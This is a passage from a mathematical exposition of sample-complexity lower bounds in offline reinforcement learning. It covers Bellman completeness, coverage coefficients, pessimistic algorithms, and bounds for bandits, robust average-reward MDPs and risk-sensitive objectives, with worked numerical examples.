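The ordinary ratio is of order $H^3$, while the aggregated ratio grows exponentially. Evaluation can therefore be exponentially hard when the data are separate transitions from a single behaviour policy.

Complete trajectories would defeat this construction because they link states two steps apart, as patient identifiers would link referrals to outcomes in the hospital example. Jia and colleagues break the link by repeating each step $K$ times. During the repeats, the target policy's action leaves the state unchanged, while the other action draws a new state from $\mu_h$. The behaviour policy chooses each action with probability 1/2 in each of $K-1$ repeats, so it draws a new state at least once with probability $1-2^{-(K-1)}$, or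 99.9% when $K=11$. The target policy never draws a new state during the repeats, so its value stays the same. The ordinary ratio at most doubles.

The final theorem concerns a setting with two actions, a class of two functions and an occupancy ratio of order $H^3$. For $\varepsilon\le1/15$, any estimator with expected accuracy $\varepsilon/(16H)$ on every instance in the class needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ trajectories.

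### What Bellman completeness adds

The standard reply to these lower bounds is to assume more about the class. Bellman completeness requires that for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, the one-step backup

$$(\mathcal T f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,f(s',\pi(s'))$$

is also in $\mathcal F$, or in a second class $\mathcal G$ that the analyst knows. This extends Duan and Wang's closure assumption to nonlinear classes.

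Completeness solves the problem of random next states. Let $L(g,f)$ be the average squared difference between $g(s,a)$ and the reward plus $f$ at the next step. The analyst scores $f$ by

$$L(f,f)-\min_{g\in\mathcal G}L(g,f).$$

Because $\mathcal G$ contains the backup of $f$, the minimum estimates how much of the squared difference comes from unavoidable randomness. In a large sample from the example with true values 0.5, 1 and 0, the corrected score is 0 for the true values and 0.05 for the wrong ones.

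For a fixed target policy, the resulting error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3\,C\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ now bounds only the target policy's occupancy ratio. This follows from a standard argument that Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, present for optimal Q-functions. The sample requirement is again polynomial and does not involve the number of states.

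Completeness is a demanding assumption because it applies to every candidate function in the class, including the wrong ones. In Foster and colleagues' construction, backing up the first family's value function in a member of the second family gives reachable states three times the value of unreachable ones. A complete class therefore needs a different function for each possible set of reachable states, so $\log|\mathcal F|$ grows in proportion to $S$.

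Adding functions to the class never destroys realizability, but Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* that a richer class can violate completeness more severely, because each new function's backup must also be in the class. An analyst who switches to a larger neural network to be safe may therefore lose the guarantee.

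Other assumptions also restore polynomial rates when combined with realizability and concentrability. Foster and colleagues' instances violate all of them.

| Added assumption | What it demands | How the hard instances violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman completeness | The class contains the backup of every candidate | Each subset needs its own function |
| A class of density ratios | A second small class contains the target policy's occupancy divided by the log's | The ratio is zero on unreachable states, so it also depends on the subset |
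| Pushforward concentrability | $p(s'\mid s,a)\le C\mu(s')$ for every transition, even from states that no policy visits | Unreachable states lead to Z, which the log does not cover |
| Deterministic transitions | Each state-action pair has only one next state | Intermediate states have two possible next states |

Jia and colleagues show that pushforward concentrability also bounds their aggregated coefficient, which explains why it is enough.

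### Completeness with an optimal Q-function

Liu and colleagues show that completeness can be insufficient for finding a good policy. They assume that $\mathcal F$ contains the optimal Q-function and is complete under backups that use the best next action, and that the log covers the optimal policy but not necessarily others. Many practical algorithms operate in this setting, including conservative Q-learning, which lowers its estimates for actions that the log does not support.

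Their hard instances use two hidden groups of $m$ states each. At the start, one of the actions $u$ and $v$ leads to group A and the other to group B. The action that leads to B also has an average reward higher by a small margin $\lambda$. After group A, the final action $z$ gives a reward of 0, one of the actions $x$ and $y$ gives 1, and the other gives $-2$. After group B, $z$ gives 1, and $x$ and $y$ give at most 0. The only final action in the log is $z$.

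Every state in both groups has an optimal value of 1, so the class cannot separate the groups. Four functions are enough for realizability and completeness. A learner who doesn't know which of $x$ and $y$ is harmful should plan to take $z$, but $z$ is good only after B, so the learner has to find out whether $u$ or $v$ leads to B. It can do this either from the small reward margin or from a hidden state that appears twice.

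For the proof, Liu and colleagues average over all assignments of states to groups. If the log has $n$ transitions from each of the three steps, at most $2n^2/m$ is the probability that any of the $2n$ recorded group states repeats. Among logs without repeats, they count the assignments consistent with each log and find nearly the same fraction in both families. With Pinsker's inequality for the rewards, the result is

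$$\mathrm{TV}(\bar P,\bar P')\ \le\ \frac{6n^2}{m}+4\lambda\sqrt n,$$

provided that $m\ge4n^2$ and $\lambda\le\tfrac14$. With 1,000 transitions per step, groups of 100 million states and a margin of 0.001, the TV is at most 0.19. The learned policy then falls short of the best one by at least 0.4 on average, although $u$ and $v$ differ by only 0.001 in optimal value.

In general, a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}\min\{\sqrt S,\lambda^{-2}\}$ transitions. When the data consist of trajectories, Jia and colleagues' method of breaking links gives a similar bound, but the minimum also includes $2^H$ and the bound is divided by a polynomial in $H$.

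This result is consistent with the guarantee for evaluating a fixed policy, because no function in the class matches the values of the policy "take $u$, then $z$", which are 0 for states in group A and 1 for states in group B. Xie et al. (2021) showed that partial coverage is enough when the class contains policies' own Q-functions and is complete for them. Golowich and Moitra (2024) proved that it is also enough for optimal Q-functions if the complete class is linear. The new lower bound applies to general classes.

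Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that make learning possible. They bound the learned policy's shortfall by the sum of an estimation error and a decision term. The estimation error measures how far the plausible Q-functions are from satisfying the true backup equation under the optimal policy. The decision term measures how badly a policy must do in some model consistent with those functions.

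Completeness controls the estimation error, as does a class that contains the optimal policy's density ratio. A third option is low Bellman rank, where the average backup error is an inner product of two $d$-dimensional vectors, one depending on the policy and the other on the candidate function. This option also requires the log to contain two independent transitions from each of many randomly drawn policies, whose vectors must cover the optimal policy's vector.

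The decision term is easier to handle when the best action beats every other by a clear margin in every state. For continuous actions, a curvature condition can replace the margin. Regularization, which penalizes departures from a reference policy, also works and requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, compared with $1/\varepsilon^4$ in earlier work. Any of these three decision conditions can be combined with any of the three estimation conditions, and seven of the nine combinations are new.

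The algorithm of Liu and colleagues chooses actions by comparing losses across all plausible models. Suppose the data leave two possibilities for the values of three actions: 1, 0 and 0.99, or 0, 1 and 0.99. Methods that pick one plausible Q-function and follow it choose one of the first two actions and risk losing 1. Liu and colleagues' algorithm chooses the third action, which is never the best but loses only 0.01 in either case.

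## From estimating a value to choosing a policy

An analyst usually evaluates a policy to decide whether to use it. When the output is a policy instead of an estimate, the error is the policy's shortfall, which is the best achievable value minus the policy's value. A badly wrong estimate may cause no shortfall, so a lower bound for policy choice needs a different kind of transition-model pair.

### Pairs with different best actions

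The general-loss version of the two-point bound applies here, with the shortfall as the loss. Suppose that every policy's shortfalls in $M$ and $M'$ add up to at least $g$. Then every learning method satisfies

$$\max\big\{\mathbb E_M[\text{shortfall}],\ \mathbb E_{M'}[\text{shortfall}]\big\}\ \ge\ \frac g2\,\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,P')\big).$$

If one policy is optimal in both instances, $g$ is zero and the bound is empty, however much the values differ.

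The clinic's original pair of models has this defect, because the intensive course's cure probability is 0.5 in one model and 0.6 in the other, both higher than the standard drug's 0.3. The value gap of 0.19 healthy months makes evaluation hard but does not affect which treatment to choose.

Suppose that the intensive course cures with probability 0.25 or 0.35. Giving it to every ill patient is then worth 0.69 or 0.93 healthy months over three months, compared with 0.81 for the standard drug. Choosing the standard drug loses 0.1175 healthy months if the probability is 0.35, and choosing the intensive course loses 0.1225 if it is 0.25. Mixing the treatments does not help, so $g$ is 0.1175, about half the value gap. With the clinic's log of 100 patients, the KL divergence is about 1.03, and every method has an expected shortfall of at least 0.017 healthy months in one of the two cases.

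Choosing a policy is never much harder than evaluating all policies at once. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the policy with the highest estimate has a shortfall of at most $2\varepsilon$. A lower bound of $\delta$ on the shortfall therefore implies a lower bound of $\delta/2$ on the error of evaluating all policies at once.

### Two arms

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves the basic bound for a bandit, an MDP with one state and one step. It measures coverage by $C^*$, the largest ratio of the best policy's occupancy to the log's. In a bandit, the best arm therefore makes up at least $1/C^*$ of the $N$ records. The other arms may be rare or missing.

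For $C^*\ge2$, let the behaviour policy pick arm 2 with probability $1/C^*$ and arm 1 otherwise. All rewards are 0 or 1. Arm 1 has mean $\tfrac12$, and arm 2 has mean $\tfrac12+\delta$ in one instance and $\tfrac12-\delta$ in the other. Each arm is worse than the other by $\delta$ in one of the instances, so $g=\delta$.

Only records of arm 2 help distinguish the instances. Each adds about $8\delta^2$ to the KL divergence, and the log contains $N/C^*$ of them on average, so

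$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{8N\delta^2}{C^*},\qquad \mathrm{TV}\le2\delta\sqrt{\frac N{C^*}}.$$

The lower bound is then $\tfrac\delta2\big(1-2\delta\sqrt{N/C^*}\big)$. It is largest at $\delta=\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*/N}$, where it equals $\tfrac1{16}\sqrt{C^*/N}$. For 10,000 records and $C^*=4$, the means in the hard instances are 0.495 and 0.505, and the lower bound on the shortfall is 0.00125.

Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain the same rate with a far smaller constant. They take $\delta=\sqrt{C^*/N}$, bound the KL divergence by 200 and apply the exponential inequality, which gives a constant of about $3.5\times10^{-88}$.

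This worst case requires the gap between the arms to shrink as the log grows. With a fixed gap, choosing the better arm can be much easier than estimating an arm's value. Suppose an analyst knows that arm 1 has mean 0.5 but doesn't know that arm 2 has mean 0.55. From 2,500 records of arm 2, the analyst estimates its mean with an average error of 0.008 but picks the wrong arm only about three times in ten million.

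### Logs that mostly contain the best arm

If $C^*$ is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half the log. The pair above violates this condition, because one behaviour policy cannot pick each of two arms more than half the time. Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore change the behaviour policy along with the rewards. In each instance, the better arm has mean $\tfrac12+\delta$ and makes up a fraction $1/C^*$ of the log, while the other arm has mean $\tfrac12$.

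The behaviour policy's probabilities no longer cancel in the likelihood ratio, so every recorded action is evidence. The KL divergence grows in proportion to $N$ even if $\delta$ is tiny, and the lower bound becomes exponentially small, of order

$$\exp\Big(-(2-C^*)\log\frac2{C^*-1}\,N\Big).$$

An analyst who knows that $C^*<2$ can choose the most frequent arm. For $C^*=1.5$, the expected shortfall of this choice is at most $e^{-0.059N}$, or about eight in a million after 200 records. The lower bound falls much faster, as $e^{-0.69N}$, but the upper bound has the right exponent, because when $\delta$ is very small the rewards carry almost no information. The best test between shares of ⅔ and ⅓ is then a majority vote, whose error probability falls at the same rate as the upper bound.

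### Pessimism

Choosing the arm with the highest average reward in the log can fail badly even when the log covers the best arm well. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a bandit with $N^3$ arms, where $N$ is the number of records and the best arm accounts for 91% of them. For instance, the best arm could always give a reward of 0.4, while every other arm gives 0.42 or 0 with equal probability. If $N$ is at least 500, the log almost certainly contains some inferior arm that appears once, with a reward of 0.42. The method then chooses such an arm, whose expected reward of 0.21 is 0.19 below that of the best arm.

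A pessimistic method subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarely tried arms. Let $\hat r(a)$ be an arm's average reward and $n(a)$ its number of records. With $A$ arms and an allowed failure probability $\alpha$, the penalty is

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2A/\alpha)}{2n(a)}},$$

and the method chooses the arm with the largest score $\hat r(a)-b(a)$. With high probability, every average is within its penalty of the arm's true mean. The chosen arm's true mean is then at least its score. That score is at least as high as the best arm's score, which falls below the best arm's true mean by at most twice the best arm's penalty. The shortfall therefore cannot exceed twice that penalty, which is of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ up to logarithms. Poor coverage of the other arms does no harm. But no single penalty level is optimal for every $C^*$. A penalty heavy enough to match the exponential rate at $C^*=1.5$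 is too heavy to achieve the $1/\sqrt N$ rate at $C^*=6$.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to linear MDPs. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, using regression to estimate the reward plus the next state's value. From each estimate it subtracts

$$\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},$$

where $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the logged pairs at step $h$. The factor $\beta$ is of order $dH$, up to logarithms. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and define

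$$U=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\sqrt{\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s_h,a_h)}.$$

With high probability, the shortfall is at most $2\beta U$. For any algorithm, some linear MDP and data-collection process make the expected ratio of the shortfall to $U$ at least a fixed constant, so the bounds match up to $\beta$ and constants.

In a finite table with deterministic transitions, each term of $U$ is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, where $n$ is the number of logged visits to the state-action pair on the best policy's path at that step. Data about other pairs don't affect the guarantee, even though the algorithm doesn't know which path is best.

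Jin and colleagues explain this by splitting a greedy method's shortfall into two parts. The first comes from estimation errors along the best policy's path. The second arises because the method chooses its policy from the same data it uses to estimate values, so it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. A large enough penalty keeps the estimates from exceeding the true values, so the second part cannot increase the shortfall.

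The lower bound applies to both greedy and pessimistic methods, so it does not by itself favour pessimism. The argument for pessimism is that its guarantee depends on the data in the same way as the lower bound, without assuming anything about how well the logged data cover other policies.

$U$ also differs from the mismatch in Duan and Wang's evaluation bound. That bound uses the length of an average feature vector, so features in opposite directions can cancel. $U$ averages the lengths of the individual vectors, because a mistake in one state does not make up for a mistake in another.

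### Many states require many hypotheses

Suppose patients come in $S$ equally common types, and the learner chooses one of two treatments for each type. In the logged data, patients of every type received treatment 2 with probability $1/C^*$, where $C^*\ge2$. For type $s$, the mean outcome is $\tfrac12$ under treatment 1 and $\tfrac12\pm\delta_s$ under treatment 2.

Two instances cannot show how the difficulty grows with $S$. If the two instances have opposite signs for every type, $g$ is the average of the $\delta_s$, and the KL divergence is about $8N/C^*$ times the average of $\delta_s^2$. Since an average is at most the square root of the average square, keeping the KL divergence constant limits $g$ to order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, regardless of $S$. Perturbing a single type gives an even smaller $g$, because that type contributes only $1/S$ of the value.

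We can fix this by letting the sign vary independently across types, which gives $2^S$ instances. Records of one type then carry no information about another, and each type has only $N/(SC^*)$ records of treatment 2. The undetectable difference therefore rises to order $\sqrt{SC^*/N}$ for every type simultaneously.

Assouad's method turns this into a proof. It applies the two-point argument to one sign at a time, keeping the other signs the same in both instances, and adds up the resulting shortfalls. For 100 types, 40,000 records and $C^*=4$, setting $\delta_s=0.025$ gives a floor of 0.00625, compared with 0.000625 for the best floor from two instances.

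Fano's method instead selects $m$ instances, any two of which differ in a fixed fraction of the signs. If $I$ bounds the KL divergence between every two data laws, any method misidentifies the instance with probability at least

$$1-\frac{I+\log2}{\log m}.$$

Since $m$ can grow exponentially in $S$, the KL divergence can be of order $S$ instead of a constant, which allows the same larger differences.

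For at least two states and one step, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the optimal shortfall is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}N}+\frac SN,$$

up to logarithms, and that a pessimistic method achieves it without knowing $C^*$.

When $C^*$ is between 1 and 2, the factor $C^*-1$ comes from a limit on the total weight of states with two plausible actions. If these states have total weight $w$ and the log must cover both actions, coverage requires a total share of $(1+w)/C^*$. This share cannot exceed 1, so $w$ is at most $C^*-1$. Each of these $S$ states has about $N(C^*-1)/S$ records, too few to reliably detect a difference of order $\sqrt{S/(N(C^*-1))}$. Multiplying this difference by the weight $C^*-1$ gives the first term.

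The second term comes from states that the log never contains. A state with probability $1/N$ is missing about 37% of the time, and $S-1$ such states together have weight of order $S/N$, so the exponential rate for a single state no longer holds. Choosing the most frequent action also stops working, because inferior actions can be the most frequent in states with total weight $C^*-1$.

### Single-policy and uniform coverage

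For discounted MDPs, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}+\frac{S}{(1-\gamma)^2N}.$$

Their own algorithm needs $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$ times as much data when $C^*$ is at least 2. They expected a penalty based on estimated variances to remove that factor, and Gen Li and colleagues achieved this in 2022. The table gives the optimal rates for large $N$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

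| Problem | Coverage | Optimal shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one step | Best arm, $C^*\ge2$ | $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ |
| One state, one step | Best arm, $C^*<2$ known | Exponentially small in $N$ |
| Several states, one step | Best policy | $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/N}+S/N$ |
| Discounted MDP | Best policy, $C^*\ge2$ | $\sqrt{SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3N)}$ |
| Discounted MDP | All $SA$ pairs equally often | $\sqrt{SA/((1-\gamma)^3N)}$ |

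The last two rates coincide when the log is uniform and the best policy visits all states equally often, because $C^*$ then equals $A$. If the log concentrates on good actions, much less data can be enough. With 100 actions and $C^*=2$, the required amount falls by a factor of 50.

### Robust average rewards

*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) applies the two-point method to policies that must work under a range of kernels. A policy's value is its long-run average reward under the worst kernel within per-step TV distance $\sigma$ of a nominal kernel. The data come from a simulator that draws $n$ next states from the nominal kernel for each state-action pair.

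The rate depends on the bias span, which measures how much the starting state can change the total reward relative to the long-run average. Let $B_0$ be the span for the nominal problem and $B_\sigma$ the span for the robust one. Up to logarithms, the total number of samples needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\times\begin{cases}\min\{B_0,B_\sigma\}&\text{if }\varepsilon\text{ is large compared with }\sigma B_0,\\ \min\{B_0,B_\sigma\}+\sigma B_\sigma^2&\text{if }\varepsilon\text{ is small compared with }\sigma B_0.\end{cases}$$

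The threshold exists because changing the kernel within the allowed range lowers the best average reward by at most $\sigma B_0$. If that loss is tolerable, the learner can solve the nominal problem. Earlier upper bounds grew with the square of a span parameter even in this case.

In the hard pair, actions 2 and 3 at one decision state lead to long-lasting rewarding states. One action is slightly more likely to succeed, and which one it is differs between the two instances. A policy that chooses the better action with probability at most ½ has a shortfall above $\varepsilon$.

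Suppose $B_0=B_\sigma=100$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. In the simulator, the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.124 and 0.120. The worst-case kernel subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving 0.024 and 0.020, which give average rewards of about 0.52 and 0.48. The difference of 0.004 in success probability therefore changes the robust average reward by about 0.04, but it is hard to detect in the data because the KL divergence reaches ¼ only after about 1,670 samples per pair. If the simulator drew from the smaller probabilities directly, about 335 would be enough.

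In general, the difference is of order $\varepsilon/B_\sigma$ and the nominal probability is of order $\sigma$. Each sample then adds order $\varepsilon^2/(\sigma B_\sigma^2)$ to the KL divergence, which explains the extra term.

The factor $SA$ here comes from the sampling model rather than from many hypotheses. Two instances determine how large $n$ must be, and the simulator must supply $n$ samples for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs, although the instances differ at only two. This proof would not give the factor if the learner could choose where to sample. Yang and colleagues also give algorithms that match the bound up to logarithmic factors, one of which does not require the spans as input.

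### Risk-sensitive objectives

The lower bound that Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove does need many hypotheses. They replace the expected reward with

$$\sup_b\big\{b+\mathbb E[u(X-b)]\big\},$$

where $X$ is the reward and $u$ is a concave, nondecreasing utility function. Setting $u(t)=t$ gives the mean. Another choice gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. The data are $K$ episodes from an unknown behaviour policy with single-policy coverage $C^*$.

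Their hard instances have $S$ ordinary states and two absorbing states, one good and one bad. At each step, the process moves from an ordinary state to each absorbing state with probability $1/(2H)$ and otherwise stays where it is. For each ordinary state and step, one hidden action raises the probability of moving to the good state by $\tau$ and lowers the probability of moving to the bad state by the same amount. The good state gives a reward of 1 in each of the last $\ell$ steps. Jin and colleagues used this construction with one ordinary state.

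The log contains about $K/(SC^*)$ records of each hidden action, up to constants, and each adds order $H\tau^2$ to the KL divergence. The hidden actions are therefore hard to find when $\tau$ is of order $\sqrt{SC^*/(HK)}$. Adding up the losses over $H$ steps gives a floor of order

$$\big[u(\ell-b^*)-u(-b^*)\big]\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}K},$$

where $b^*$ maximizes $b+\tfrac1{2H}u(\ell-b)+(1-\tfrac1{2H})u(-b)$. The written proof uses the number of times the log contains the hidden action where it needs the probability that the learner chooses it. Bounding that probability through TV gives the same rate.

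For the ordinary mean, the bracketed term equals $\ell$. If $\ell$ is proportional to $H$, the lower bound is of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{C^*S/K}$, while Wang and colleagues' upper bound is of order $H^2\sqrt{C^*S/K}$.

The theorem does not show that risk aversion makes learning harder. For a concave $u$ with the usual normalization (slope 1 at zero), the bracket is at most $\ell/(1-\tfrac1{2H})$, barely more than for the mean. For CVaR, the bracket is zero whenever $\alpha<1-\tfrac1{2H}$. For example, at $\alpha=0.1$, the worst tenth of outcomes in this construction earn nothing whatever the learner does, so the hidden actions don't affect the CVaR. Wang and colleagues illustrate exponential growth in the horizon with $u(t)=(e^{|\alpha|t}-1)/|\alpha|$, but this function is convex, so it describes a preference for risk and falls outside their definition.
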